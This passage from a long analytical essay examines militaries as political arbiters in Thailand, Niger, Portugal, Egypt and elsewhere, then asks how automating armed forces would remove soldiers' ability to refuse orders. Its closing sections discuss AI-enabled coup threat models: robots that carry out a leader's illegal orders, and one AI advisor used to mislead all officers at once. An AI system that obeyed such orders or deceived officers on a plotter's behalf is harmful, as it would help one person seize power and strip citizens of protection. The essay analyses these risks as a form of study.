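| 2008 | Samak Sundaravej | Accepted payment for presenting a television cookery programme |
| 2008 | Somchai Wongsawat | Electoral fraud by a party executive, for which the court dissolved the party and banned its leaders |
| 2014 | Yingluck Shinawatra | Improperly transferred the head of the National Security Council |
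| 2024 | Srettha Thavisin | Appointed a minister who had served a prison sentence for contempt of court |
| 2025 | Paetongtarn Shinawatra | Broke ethical rules in a telephone call with Cambodia's former leader |

All five came from Thaksin's side of politics. Judges also dissolved his original party in 2007, a smaller ally in 2019, and the reformist Future Forward in 2020. In August 2024 the court dissolved Future Forward's successor, Move Forward, after ruling that its campaign to amend the royal-insult law amounted to an attempt to overthrow the system of government.

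Some of these cases had a real basis in law, and the judges do not vote as a bloc; they split five to four over Srettha. But when Prayut reached the constitution's eight-year limit in office, the court gave him more time by ruling in 2022 that the count began only with the 2017 constitution. The court's neutrality is also in doubt because the bodies that approved its members after 2014 owed their own seats to the coup.

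Panduprasert warns that a quiet army is not necessarily weak, since a military that gets what it wants from behind the scenes has no need to seize power. On that view, the senate and the court made coups unnecessary for a while. However, the judges had issued rulings of this kind since 2006, and there is little evidence that soldiers directed the judges.

### The regiments that moved to the palace

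A decree of 30 September 2019 transferred the 1st and 11th Infantry Regiments, both based in Bangkok, from the army to the Royal Security Command, which answers to the king. The lower house approved it by 374 votes to 70. The Future Forward party cast the votes against, objecting that there was no emergency to justify the emergency procedure the government had used.

The 2019 decree built on a 2017 law that, according to Prachatai, moved five agencies, including the Royal Security Command, out of the ministries and the police and allowed the king to organise them as he pleased. Tattep Ruangprapaikitseree, an activist in exile, argues in Prachatai that the decree created a chain of command entirely outside civilian oversight.

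The change matters a good deal for coups because holding Bangkok has required the troops stationed there. Before 2019 those regiments took orders from the army chief, who claimed to act for the king, but they now answer to the king's own command. Politicians and officers told Supalak that no other unit would dare to move against that command. He thinks a coup remains possible if the palace agrees to one. If both views are right, the transfer has made a coup against the king's wishes much harder but has done little to protect an elected government.

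A monarch with his own regiments can act without the ministers that Constant's neutral king had to rely on. Thailand has not yet had a crisis in which the cabinet, the army chief and the Royal Security Command disagreed, so nobody outside the palace knows how the king would use those troops in one.

The king has also built ties inside the regular army. Soon after his accession, he chose fifteen senior officers for special training. Supalak found members of this group, the "Red Rim" soldiers, in many of the most important commands.

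### A border war, an election and the coup bills

Elected ministers had little control over the army when fighting began with Cambodia in 2025. A clash on 28 May killed a Cambodian soldier. In June Paetongtarn, then prime minister, phoned Cambodia's former leader Hun Sen, who later made a recording of the call public. In it she seemed to treat her own regional commander as an opponent. The Constitutional Court suspended her on 1 July. The post of defence minister was also vacant, and Fulcrum reports that a military-dominated committee took charge of the crisis and put the border districts under martial law. That month the regional commander said that his troops could retaliate without waiting for the government's orders.

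Five days of heavy fighting began on 24 July. Civilian leaders agreed a ceasefire on the 28th, but the shooting stopped only after commanders from the two armies met the next day. Many Thais approved of the army's role. In a June poll of 1,310 people, quoted by Fulcrum, 62.5 per cent trusted the armed forces most to handle the dispute, and 12 per cent had high trust in the government.

Anutin Charnvirakul, whose conservative Bhumjaithai Party is close to the army and the palace, became prime minister that September after the court permanently removed Paetongtarn. He defeated Pheu Thai's candidate, Chaikasem, who had refused to resign in 2014. Border fighting resumed in December and lasted until another ceasefire. In February 2026 Bhumjaithai won what Pongsudhirak, in *Thailand's Royalist Right Turn*, calls a decisive victory over the People's Party, Move Forward's successor. Unusually, the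 establishment's preferred party had won a national election outright, so the generals had no unwelcome result to overturn. Voters also backed the drafting of a new constitution in a same-day referendum.

The army has done well under Anutin. Fulcrum's *Thailand's Defence Budget* finds his government more willing than its predecessors to meet the military's wishes on spending and weapons. The king approved 805 military appointments in September 2026, and the Thai newspaper Bangkokbiznews (2026) reported that the cadet school class of the army chief, General Pana Klaeoplodtuk, now dominates all three services. Chambers, quoted in Political Prisoners in Thailand's *Monarchy, police and military* (2026), adds that the same group holds civilian security posts, including defence minister. Pana must retire in September 2027.

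The border with Cambodia remains tense, and in June a regional commander was preparing for a possible third round of fighting, according to The Star's *Thai army stresses readiness as Cambodian tanks monitored* (2026). Anutin and seventeen other ministers face a no-confidence debate from 7 December. Lohatepanont (2026), in *Bhumjaithai's Three-Pronged Threats*, expects them to survive it easily.

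Thai law punishes the overthrow of the constitution with death or life imprisonment, but successful coup-makers pardon themselves. Reformers have therefore tried to change the army's internal rules. The Defence Act of 2008 gives control over the promotion of generals to a committee on which serving officers outnumber ministers. In December 2024 a Pheu Thai member of parliament, Prayut Siripanich, proposed giving the cabinet a say in those promotions. His bill would also have let the prime minister suspend an officer suspected of planning a coup, and let soldiers refuse an order to join one. He withdrew it within days, after Pheu Thai's coalition partners objected.

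Anutin was among those who objected to the bill, arguing that no law can stop a coup. He is right that a junta can repeal any law once it takes power. But the bill was meant to work in the months and hours before a coup, when a prime minister might still remove a plotter and a colonel might want a reason not to take part. Pheu Thai is now in Anutin's cabinet, and the generals still choose their own successors.

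## Whether armies have been fair or useful arbiters

In Brazil, Turkey and Thailand, officers who stepped in to settle a crisis went on to govern for years, which gives reason to doubt their claim to be arbiters. Armies elsewhere have sometimes done better, and defenders of military intervention rely on those cases.

### The guardians' best cases

Mamadou Tandja won Niger's presidency in free elections in 1999. In 2009, near the end of his last permitted term, he called a referendum to extend it. He had already dissolved parliament, and when the Constitutional Court ruled against him, he dissolved the court too. The referendum gave him three more years. On 18 February 2010, soldiers stormed the palace and arrested him. Their junta held free elections early the next year, and a former opposition leader, Mahamadou Issoufou, became president. The judges had answered the legal question in 2009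 but, unlike the soldiers, had no means of making Tandja obey.

Ozan Varol, a law professor born in Istanbul under military rule, turned this kind of case into a theory in *The Democratic Coup d'Etat* (2012). He accepts that every coup is undemocratic in itself, since officers take power by force, but argues that some lead to democracy. *Guest Post* (Varol, 2013) gives the conditions. The army must be responding to popular opposition to an authoritarian or totalitarian government. Elections must be unable to remove the ruler because he would not leave if he lost. The officers must then hold free and fair elections soon after the coup. In a later definition, quoted in UNAM's *Temas de Estrategia* (2019), Varol adds that the soldiers must return to barracks, and compares such a coup to chemotherapy, "an extreme measure reserved for extreme cases".

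His main example is Portugal. On 25 April 1974 officers of the Armed Forces Movement overthrew the Estado Novo, a dictatorship that had lasted 48 years, and voters elected a parliament two years later. The new constitution let a council of officers rule on whether laws were constitutional, which gave the military something close to a written moderating power. Parliament abolished the council in 1982, and the officers accepted the decision.

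The officers wanted to end the wars in Portugal's colonies and reform relations between the army and the government, according to Dahl and Gleditsch (2023) in *Clouds with silver linings*. They had not set out to build a democracy. Some were close to the Communist Party, and many people feared a Marxist dictatorship. Mass rallies against the communists in 1975 strengthened the moderate officers. The coup removed the old regime, but civilians did much to determine what replaced it.

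Varol's conditions also rule out most of what guardian armies have done. He excludes coups against corrupt or incompetent politicians, because voters can remove them. For the same reason, he rejects the Egyptian army's overthrow of President Mohamed Morsi in July 2013, a year after Morsi won an election that many considered free and fair. Defenders of that coup reply that Morsi had issued a declaration in November 2012 that put his decrees beyond the reach of the courts. Morsi withdrew it under pressure from protesters, though some of its effects remained. Varol answers that nothing indicated Morsi would rig the next election or refuse to leave if he lost.

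Varol (2017) is less strict about Turkey in 1960. *The Democratic Coup d'État* praises the liberal constitution that followed the coup and calls the overthrown government authoritarian. But Adnan Menderes had won three elections, and nobody can know whether he would have accepted defeat in a fourth. If a scholar with decades of hindsight can apply the test unevenly, officers in a crisis are unlikely to do better.

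### What followed coups

*Putsch for Democracy* (Goemans and Marinov, 2008) examines whether competitive elections followed successful coups within five years. Before 1990, most coup leaders kept power. Between 1991 and 2001, most coups led to elections, and an early draft called *Electoral Reversals* put the share after 1990 at 74 per cent. Goemans and Marinov attribute the change to foreign pressure, since the countries that depended most on Western aid were the first to hold elections after coups.

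Elections are a weak measure, though, because rulers can rig them and hold them for show (Oxford University Press blog, 2016). Thyne and Powell's *Coup d'état or Coup d'Autocracy* instead measures democratization, using data from 1950 to 2008. It focuses on autocracies, because most coups happen there, and finds that a recent coup made a transition to democracy more likely.

Dahl and Gleditsch give three reasons why a new ruler might hold elections: foreign donors demand them, he needs some claim to legitimacy, and he has to think about his own safety. They cite figures from the political scientist Michael Miller showing that about 2 per cent of leaders who leave office by regular means are in prison or dead within a year, against 37 per cent of those forced out. A general who faces Constant's choice between power and the scaffold may decide an election is the safest way out.

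George Derpanopoulos, Erica Frantz, Barbara Geddes and Joseph Wright, whom Dahl and Gleditsch count among the sceptics, recorded whether each of 285 dictatorships between 1950 and 2015 gave way to democracy or to another dictatorship. The share of successful coups against dictators that led to democracy within two years rose from 14 per cent during the Cold War to 40 per cent afterwards, but half of the later coups began a new dictatorship. In their statistical model, a recent coup raised the chance of a new dictatorship by 19 percentage points during the Cold War and by 27 points after it. They found no reliable effect on the chance of democracy. State violence also tended to rise when one dictatorship replaced another.

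### Why the estimates disagree

Miller objected that their method left out the most relevant cases. The model compared years within a single regime, in order to separate the effect of a coup from everything else about that regime. Let $X_{it}$ equal 1 if regime $i$ had a coup in year $t$ or the two years before, and 0 otherwise. The estimate then depends on

$$X_{it} - \bar{X}_i$$

where $\bar{X}_i$ is the regime's own average. A junta that seizes power and hands it over within two years has a value of 1 in every year and an average of 1, so the difference is always zero. Short-lived juntas therefore count for nothing in the estimate, although they are what Varol's theory is about. When Miller compared years within a country instead, coups after the Cold War did go with democratization.

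The sceptics had reported the same result in an appendix. In reply they listed the 16 short-lived regimes left out of their main model, half of which became democracies. Four of those eight had come to power by overthrowing a democracy, as in Thailand in 2006, and they deserve little credit for restoring it. The other four were in Haiti after a coup in 1988, Guinea-Bissau in 2003, Niger in 2010 and Egypt in 2011. Another coup later ended elected government in all four countries, after about a year in Haiti and Egypt, in 2012 in Guinea-Bissau and in 2023 in Niger.

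Whether a coup looks like a success therefore depends a lot on how long one waits to judge it. After two years, all four looked like successes. Dahl and Gleditsch cite Miller's finding that half of all democratic transitions after coups fail within ten years. Miller still thinks coups can matter. Miller's *Research Interests* describes a book on 139 democratic transitions, many of which followed a coup or another shock that left an autocrat insecure. But coups also tend to happen in regimes that are already in trouble, and some of those regimes would have fallen without one.

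The choice of cases matters too. Predictive Heuristics' *Good coup, bad coup* (2015) quotes a list of African coups that led to competitive elections. The list includes Mali in 2012, where soldiers overthrew an elected president weeks before a scheduled election.

Dahl and Gleditsch suggest that the missing factor is whether people were already protesting. They studied all countries from 1950 to 2019 and measured changes of any size on the Polity scale, which runs from −10 for full autocracy to 10 for full democracy. In their model, the effect of a coup or a protest movement halves every two years. The first-year estimates below are sums of their coefficients.

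| What happened | Countries that were not democracies | All countries |
|---|---|---|
| Successful coup, no mass movement | −1.0 | −1.2 |
| Mass movement, no coup | +1.1 | +1.1 |
| Successful coup and mass movement | +1.7 | +0.1 |
| Failed coup and mass movement | +2.3 | +2.2 |

In countries that were not democracies, a successful coup during mass protest was associated with a larger gain than protest alone, which supports Varol's view that popular opposition matters. When democracies are included, almost all of that gain disappears, and protest without a coup is associated with a much larger one. In both columns, the largest gains followed failed coups, after which the plotters did not hold power. In the first column, the difference between failed and successful coups could be due to chance, because few cases combine a coup with a mass movement.

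Recent coups offer less support for the optimistic view. University of Florida's *Towards Praetorian-led Electoral Authoritarianism* (2026), which summarises an article by Sebastian Elischer on the coups in French-speaking Africa since 2020, reports that in Chad, Gabon and Guinea the men who had taken power held elections within five years and won them. All three cases would be successes in a study that counted any election as success, but they fail Varol's test. Aid donors may also have less influence than they did in the 1990s. Journal of Democracy's *News & Updates* lists an article arguing that the international norm against coups has lost momentum.

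### Neutral, effective and temporary

These studies mostly measure what kind of regime followed a coup. They do not measure whether the army treated the parties fairly, and they miss many acts of arbitration. Many of them use Powell and Thyne's dataset, which counts only illegal and overt attempts to unseat the sitting executive, so it omits cases in which a general quietly tells a president to change his cabinet.

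People who praise or condemn an intervention often treat three questions as one: whether the army was neutral, whether it ended the crisis, and whether it gave up power. The answers can differ within a single case. In February 1997 Ecuador's Congress removed President Abdalá Bucaram for mental incapacity, without a medical examination, and chose its own leader, Fabián Alarcón, to replace him. Vice-President Rosalía Arteaga also claimed the office. The high command withdrew its support from Bucaram and backed a compromise under which Arteaga served about two days before Congress elected Alarcón.

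| Case | Was the army neutral? | Did it end the crisis? | Did it give up power? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portugal, 1974 | No. Officers overthrew the regime, then split among themselves | Only after a year and a half of turmoil | Largely by 1976, fully in 1982 |
| Ecuador, 1997 | Doubtful. The settlement favoured Congress's candidate | Yes, within days | It never took office |
| Niger, 2010 | No, but it opposed a president who had defied the courts | Yes | Yes, in 2011 |
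| Egypt, 2013 | No | No. Security forces killed hundreds of protesters that August | No. The general who led the coup became president |

Neutrality is the hardest of these to find. Global Americans' *Putting lipstick on a pig* notes that soldiers claimed to be upholding the constitution in Venezuela in 2002, Honduras in 2009, Egypt in 2013 and Turkey in 2016. The Honduran soldiers had a better legal argument than most, because the Supreme Court had ordered President Manuel Zelaya's arrest, but they flew him to Costa Rica instead. The army's chief lawyer admitted to the *Miami Herald* that sending him abroad was illegal, and said that officers with their training could not work with a left-wing government.

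An arbiter can be useful without being neutral, as Niger's army was in 2010. The soldiers sided with the court, and their action was defensible because the court had already ruled independently. An army cannot supply such a ruling by claiming to stand above politics.

Coups are also poor at ending crises. Dahl and Gleditsch report that fewer than half of coup leaders are still in power after two years, and fewer than a quarter after six. A coup makes another one more likely, and a study they cite found that the risk remained elevated five years later.

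It is easier to check whether an army has left power than whether it was neutral, but officers can leave office and keep much of their influence. Varol himself describes the army as a self-interested actor that tries to write its preferences into the new constitution. The Conversation's *Military coups in Africa* sets a stricter standard than leaving office, counting a junta as withdrawn only if it neither takes part nor interferes in the elections after the coup. Withdrawal by this standard is necessary for democracy but does not guarantee it.

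### Does a waiting arbiter discourage compromise?

An army that settles a dispute well may still make later disputes worse, because politicians who expect soldiers to rescue them have less reason to bargain with their opponents. Economists call this moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when someone else will bear part of the consequences.

The effect depends on what each side expects from the army. Suppose two parties are dividing power worth 1 in total. If they fail to agree, the army steps in with probability p. Party A expects a share a if that happens, party B expects b, and an unresolved deadlock is worth d to each. Neither will accept less than it expects to get by refusing, so a deal is possible only if

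$$p(a + b) + 2(1 - p)d \le 1$$

Let d be 0.2. With no army to call on, p is zero and the two parties' minimum demands add up to 0.4, leaving plenty of room for a deal. If the army steps in 60 per cent of the time and each party expects half, the demands add up to 0.76. A deal is still possible, but there is less to gain from it. If each party believes the officers secretly favour it and expects 0.8, the demands add up to 1.12 and no deal can satisfy both. If both think the generals will keep power for themselves and expect only 0.1 each, the total falls to 0.28, and compromise becomes easier than with no army.

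Laboratory evidence fits the first part of this reasoning. In bargaining experiments that the economist Orley Ashenfelter and colleagues published in 1992, people reached agreement most often when there was no arbitrator and failure left both sides with nothing. However, the experiments did not involve politicians or an armed arbitrator.

Evidence from real crises is mostly indirect. War on the Rocks describes alliances between civilians and officers against shared civilian opponents as common, with examples from Syria, Iraq and Turkey, and reports that the officers who overthrew Morsi had mobilised the protest movement against him. A few months before his overthrow, Egypt's main opposition alliance had announced a boycott of the coming parliamentary election, although Morsi was unpopular and the alliance might have done well. Brazil's UDN and Thailand's Democrats also looked to soldiers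 or judges after losing elections. Ecuador's 1997 settlement did not last. Soldiers helped bring down President Jamil Mahuad in January 2000, and in April 2005 the high command withdrew its support from President Lucio Gutiérrez after Congress voted to remove him.

None of this proves moral hazard. Countries with weak parties and distrusted courts may have both frequent deadlocks and political armies, without either causing the other. A proper test would compare similar disputes in which politicians had different expectations of the army, but those expectations are hard to measure. The threat of force has also sometimes pushed politicians to compromise. Spain's parties bargained in the late 1970s partly because they feared that the army would take power from all of them, and Brazil's Congress compromised in 1961 under threat of civil war. Moral hazard seems greatest when one party has good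 reason to think the officers are on its side, as has usually been the case with guardian armies.

### Refusing an order and taking power

Varol presents Tunisia's army beside Egypt's as one that helped open the way to democracy, but Tunisia's generals, unlike Egypt's, did not form a government. Protests had spread across the country by January 2011, and the army would not use force to save President Zine el-Abidine Ben Ali. By some accounts General Rachid Ammar told Ben Ali he was finished, though others doubt that anyone ever ordered Ammar to fire on the crowds. Ben Ali fled to Saudi Arabia, the speaker of parliament became interim president as the constitution provided, and Tunisians elected an assembly that October.

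In Egypt the army also declined to shoot the crowds in 2011, but its senior officers then took over from President Hosni Mubarak. Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz (APSA-CP, 2024) describe "endgame coups", in which senior officers step in to subvert a revolution and keep their own place in an authoritarian coalition. That seems to describe Egypt's generals better than Varol's account does, given the coup they carried out two years later.

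Political scientists have a fairly good idea of why armies abandon rulers. Eva Bellin, writing after the Arab uprisings, stressed how a ruler had built his army. Officers who owe their careers to general rules, as in Tunisia, can expect to survive his fall, whereas officers tied to him by family or sect, as in the core units of Syria's army, may fall with him. She also thought the size of the protests mattered, because shooting a huge, peaceful crowd can wreck an army's discipline and reputation. Zoltan Barany, in *How Armies Respond to Revolutions and Why* (2016), gives most weight to the army's internal cohesion and how officers regard the regime, but also considers the size of the protests and the prospect of foreign intervention.

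Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 violent and nonviolent resistance campaigns between 1900 and 2006, and found that 53 per cent of the nonviolent ones succeeded, against 26 per cent of the violent ones. They attribute this partly to large peaceful movements drawing in people whom soldiers know, which makes orders to shoot harder to carry out. But soldiers also desert rulers who already look doomed, for the same reasons that undecided officers join the winning side in a coup, so defection is partly a sign of a movement's success as well as a cause of it.

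One can defend such refusals without defending coups. A soldier who refuses to fire on a peaceful crowd has to judge only that the order is wrong, and he gains no power by refusing. A general who removes a president has to decide that the president must go and that the army may remove him, and then choose a successor. A soldier can also refuse alone, whereas a coup needs officers who control large units and expect others to follow.

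The distinction has limits, because an army can decide a dispute by refusing orders selectively, as Thailand's did between 2008 and 2010. A useful check is whether the officers would refuse the same order if it came from the other side. The content of the order also matters, since no ruler is entitled to have unarmed people killed, but clearing armed men from a parliament is a lawful duty.

An army that refuses once does not become a reliable guard against the next abuse of power either. In July 2021 Tunisia's elected president, Kais Saied, suspended parliament and began to rule by decree. Soldiers and an armoured vehicle were blocking the gates when the speaker arrived to hold a session.

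## What automation removes

Ben Ali in 2011 and Saied in 2021 both depended on Tunisian soldiers who could have chosen differently. Automated forces would need far fewer people capable of making such a choice. The machines would obey whoever held a command credential, meaning the code, key or account used to verify that an order is authorised.

Officers influence a political crisis by refusing or delaying orders, sharing doubts with colleagues, splitting into camps, bargaining with politicians and sometimes seizing power. Automation would weaken all of these forms of influence, and weakening officers' ability to seize power would be a gain.

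### The argument from loyal machines

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the AI research institute Forethought, that even dictators have always depended on other people. They need soldiers to fight for them, civil servants to run the state, and workers to keep the economy going. Each of these groups has some power because it can refuse to work. If machines could do all this work and were loyal to one person, that person could rule without anyone else's consent.

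The argument concerns AI that outperforms top human experts at planning, weapons design and hacking, and robots that can fully replace a soldier. The three wrote in April 2025 that such systems were far more capable than those that existed then. They also think the loyalty could arise without a plot. In one of their scenarios, tension with a rival power leads an army to buy robot soldiers in a hurry. The head of state insists that the robots obey him because he is the commander-in-chief. Developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state without settling which takes priority, so the robots will carry out some of his illegal orders.

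In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson told the podcaster Filan that automation would also weaken resistance after a coup. He recalled a military government in Ghana that gave way to a more democratic one because so much of society was dissatisfied with it. A ruler with capable enough machines could replace the people who stopped cooperating, so a general strike would be much less effective. The ruler could eventually replace his own allies too.

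The historical part of this argument is sound, except that plotters and rulers have never needed a whole army to take or keep power. They have needed some soldiers to act and the others not to interfere. In 1967, Lieutenant Arthur held Ghana's generals back for a time with about 120 men. Automation could therefore give a ruler an obedient strike force long before it removed the people who might oppose him.

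### Weapons, staff work and command in 2026

Which people automation removes from an army depends on what the army automates. Automating weapons replaces the people who aim and fire. Automating staff work replaces the officers who collect information, draw up plans and pass on orders. Automating command would replace the person who decides whether to use force and against whom.

Drones carry out about 80 per cent of strike missions on both sides of the war in Ukraine, according to *Defining Autonomy*, published in mid-2026 by CSIS, a Washington research institute. Software that recognises targets and helps with navigation is routine there. But one hit by a first-person-view drone still takes three to six people. The team includes a pilot who steers the drone through its camera, someone to watch the sensor feeds, an engineer to prepare the payload and a commander to approve the strike. Most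 unmanned systems become useless if jamming cuts the link to their operator. Russia has come closest to removing that link with its V2U drone, but CSIS found that nobody had fielded a system that could independently plan its route, find its target and choose how to strike it.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the Pentagon is not publicly known to use any frontier AI model (one of the most capable general-purpose systems) in an autonomous weapon. Its rules would allow a good deal of autonomy, though. Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon last updated in January 2023 according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that this does not require a human in the loop. Someone must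 assess the setting and decide to deploy the weapon, but it can then operate on its own, so a single human judgement may cover many shots.

In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered a revision of the directive within 90 days. The Pentagon does not appear to have published one by early December. Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary that a hasty revision might limit commanders' and operators' ability to use their judgement. The Senate Armed Services Committee has approved a draft defence bill that would put the human-judgement requirement into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

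Staff software has spread quickly too. Ukraine's Delta system combines reports from drones, satellites, acoustic sensors and civilians on a shared map, and keeps friendly drones out of each other's way. Russia is building an equivalent called Svod. In March 2026 the Pentagon made the Maven Smart System, which the military uses for intelligence and targeting, a permanent programme and in effect the core of its plan to link all the services. CSIS criticises the result as fragmented because each service is still building its own system. This fragmentation is bad for fighting a war, but it also makes directing everything from a single screen harder for one person. CSIS also expects such software to select and engage targets soon without a human operator.

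Humans still hold military command. The White House memorandum keeps commanders accountable for how their forces use AI and defines the chain of command as a succession of "individuals". Traditional rules of engagement also limit how the military uses AI, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, though Directive 3000.09 does not set out specific protocols for testing AI.

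The largest planned change is in which humans are in charge. On 30 September 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer and new career paths for robotics specialists (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command to fuse and enhance military drone*). An internal memo of 30 November calls for an initial capability by 1 October 2027 and for the Pentagon to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The command needs legislation, but according to the memo, the defence secretary can delegate existing authorities if Congress does not act. The command's approved mission is mainly to build and sustain unmanned forces, so it is unclear how many it would direct in the field.

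On this evidence, no army could hold a capital city with machines alone in December 2026. People still decide whether to use force, against whom and under what rules. They also pilot most of the drones and approve most of the strikes.

### From twenty people to one

A simple illustration, with invented numbers, shows what happens to refusal as the number of people falls. Suppose a president orders the arrest of the judges of the supreme court. The order needs N people, and each of them refuses with probability 0.1, whatever the others do. The chance of at least one refusal is

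$$1 - 0.9^{N}$$

If each person needed to carry out an order has an independent 10 per cent chance of refusing, the chance that at least one refuses depends on how many people the order needs. With a staff planner, several unit commanders and a few key soldiers, 20 people in all, it is 88 per cent. With only an officer to prepare the order and an operator to send it to the machines, it falls to 19 per cent. It is 10 per cent with the operator alone, and zero if the president holds the credential and can enter the order himself.

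In practice, officers' refusals are correlated, because officers have had the same training, hear the same news and try to guess what the others will do. An officer is therefore more likely to obey if he expects his colleagues to obey, and more likely to refuse if he hears that someone else has refused.

The table compares three cases. In each, a person refuses 10 per cent of the time on average. In the second case, half of the orders look dubious to everyone, and each person has a 19 per cent chance of refusing them. The other half look routine, and the chance is 1 per cent. In the third case, everyone follows the same signal, so either all refuse or none does.

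| People needed | Independent decisions | Partly shared | Fully shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88% | 58% | 10% |
| 2 | 19% | 18% | 10% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Shared judgement makes a lone refusal less likely, so the calculation that assumes independent decisions overstates how much protection a large army gives. But it also makes mass refusal far more likely. If 20 people decide independently, the chance that at least half of them refuse is about one in 140,000. If they all follow the same signal, it is 10 per cent. Mass refusal is also the stronger protection, because a ruler can usually replace one stubborn colonel but can't quickly replace half the chain of command.

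Copies of the same software are an extreme case of shared judgement. A thousand identical drones will all obey an order or all refuse it, because their developers made that decision in advance. No drone will change its response because another has held back.

A smaller group is also easier to choose. A president who needs 20 people has to accept many he would not have picked, but he can hand-pick two. If each of the two would refuse only one time in a hundred, the chance that either refuses is about 2 per cent. The people who remain may also notice less. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) cites research on automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, which suggests that people who only monitor a system lose track of events and find it harder to step in. Military oversight may then become, in the paper's words, "more formal than meaningful in practice". An estimate of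 the chance of refusal should therefore count someone who only monitors a system as less than one full person.

### Delay, doubt, division and bargaining

Officers often stall when they would not dare refuse. In 1961 Brazil's service ministers could not crush their opponents quickly, and Congress used the delay to find a compromise. An automated force can act as soon as it receives an order, and it pauses only if someone has designed it to. Losing the ability to stall can also be good. In January 2023 Brazilian soldiers kept the police away from a camp full of rioters for a night, and a force that could not stall would not have given the rioters that time.

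Automating staff work would do the most damage by making it harder for officers to share doubts. A plan for a coup or self-coup passes through planners, signallers and transport officers, any of whom may call a friend or an investigator. An officer's tip-off made the Turkish plotters of 2016 start early, while the streets were full. If software drew up the plan, it might begin before anyone outside the plot learned of it. Officers would also have fewer colleagues to consult. Forethought describes a further danger if most of them rely on one AI system for advice, because whoever controls that system could use it to tell them all at once that a coup has already succeeded. Each officer would think the advice was private and wouldn't know that the others had received the same message.

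How automation affects splits within the armed forces depends on how many credentials control the machines. If one credential controls them all, the force cannot divide, and the country avoids the kind of half-successful rising that led Spain into civil war in 1936. If several officials hold separate credentials and support different claimants, the machines can still fight each other. The officers Singh interviewed about coups said they would rather join a side they disliked than fire on fellow soldiers. Machines have no such reluctance, so a divided automated army might be less likely to reunite without a fight. The people directing it would still have reasons to avoid fighting, but protecting their own soldiers' lives would no longer be one of them.

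Generals can bargain with politicians because politicians need their troops. A president who can deploy machines without the generals has no reason to offer them anything, whether they want a bigger budget or a promise to respect an election result. Turkey's prime minister resigned in 1971 because he believed the commanders would carry out their threat to take power. They could not have made that threat with machines he could switch off. Elected governments in Turkey and Thailand would have been much freer without such threats. But in Brazil in 1961, officers' ability to refuse orders also protected the president's elected successor.

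### Officers without troops

The strongest argument for automation is that it could end the traditional coup, which needs soldiers who will follow their officers. If machines replace those soldiers and accept orders only from a lawful government, a colonel would have no regiment to march on the capital. Thailand has had at least a dozen coups since 1932, and its elected governments would gain a great deal from an army that no general could lead against them.

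Automation would also prevent the coups that defenders of military intervention admire. If Niger's troops had answered only to Mamadou Tandja, they could not have removed him in 2010. With similarly obedient troops, Portugal's dictatorship might have survived 1974.

The gain also depends on generals not having the credentials to command the machines. A general who could direct most of them himself would need fewer accomplices than earlier coup plotters did. Someone who hacked the control systems could seize the machines without holding any rank or office.

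Whether a country benefits from automating its armed forces depends on which danger it faces. Davidson told Filan that mature democracies have proved robust against military coups, but much less so against leaders who remove the checks on their own power, citing Hungary and Venezuela. A mature democracy would therefore gain protection against coups, which it rarely suffers, and lose one of its defences against the likelier threat, because soldiers could no longer refuse a leader's orders. A country with weak presidents and ambitious colonels might reasonably make that trade, though it would have less protection if a strong president later took office.

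### Technicians, slow change and machines that refuse

Critics of this view can object that machines need people too. Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month, and people have to build, arm and repair them and keep updating their software with new data. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) argues that the complexity and uncertainty of conflict tend to frustrate ambitious military automation, and that armies that adopt AI are likely to need more elaborate institutions to make it work. On that view, automation moves people to other jobs, where they could still refuse orders, much as Brazilian sergeants did in 1961 when they grounded their planes.

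This objection holds against the idea of a ruler who needs nobody, at least with the machines of 2026. It is weaker against a coup, which may be over in a day. The sergeants knew what the planes were for, but a technician who charges drone batteries may not know how the drones will be used. Factory workers could stop production, but a ruler who already had enough working machines could wait. Forethought replies that machines could eventually do the building and repairing as well, though that would require much more advanced robots than any army has.

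The companies that supply the software could refuse too. Anthropic turned down a Pentagon request for "full, unrestricted access" to its models, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said frontier AI was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. The White House memorandum requires agencies to make sure that no company can disable or degrade an AI system that American forces depend on. Soldiers in combat have good reason to want this, but it also means that a supplier could not switch the system off if a president misused it.

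A second objection is that automation will come slowly, so people will have time to notice the danger and many human soldiers will remain to resist it. Forethought accepts that full automation will not happen overnight, but answers that a plotter does not need the whole army. Davidson told Filan that a loyal tenth could be enough if the rest did nothing during the crisis. That condition is hard to meet. The Turkish plotters of 2016, who had a much smaller share of the armed forces, lost because other commanders publicly opposed them. A president would have an easier start than those plotters, since many soldiers would assume his orders were lawful.

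The pace may not stay slow either. After a US fighter went down over Iran in April 2026, the rescue of its two crew members took 155 aircraft and hundreds of people. CSIS uses the case to argue for moving humans back from the front. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) predicts that military leaders will inevitably want to replace people with machines that are faster and possibly cheaper. None of these motives concerns coups, so an army could give up the protection that human refusal provides without ever deciding to.

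Human soldiers often obey when they should not. Thai troops fired on protesters in 1973, 1992 and 2010, and Egyptian security forces killed hundreds in August 2013. In Metin Gürcan's survey, nine in ten Turkish officers said they would not carry out an unlawful order, but that is easy to say on a form. Armies seldom record refusals, so nobody can be very confident about how common they are. Machines should therefore be compared with soldiers as they actually behave, and in some cases machines would have done no worse.

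A count of refusals leaves out the orders that rulers never gave because they expected to be refused. Bolsonaro signed no decree in 2022 after two of his commanders turned him down. The possibility of refusal can restrain a ruler even if most soldiers would obey most of the time, provided he cannot be sure of them. A machine that reliably obeys would remove that uncertainty.

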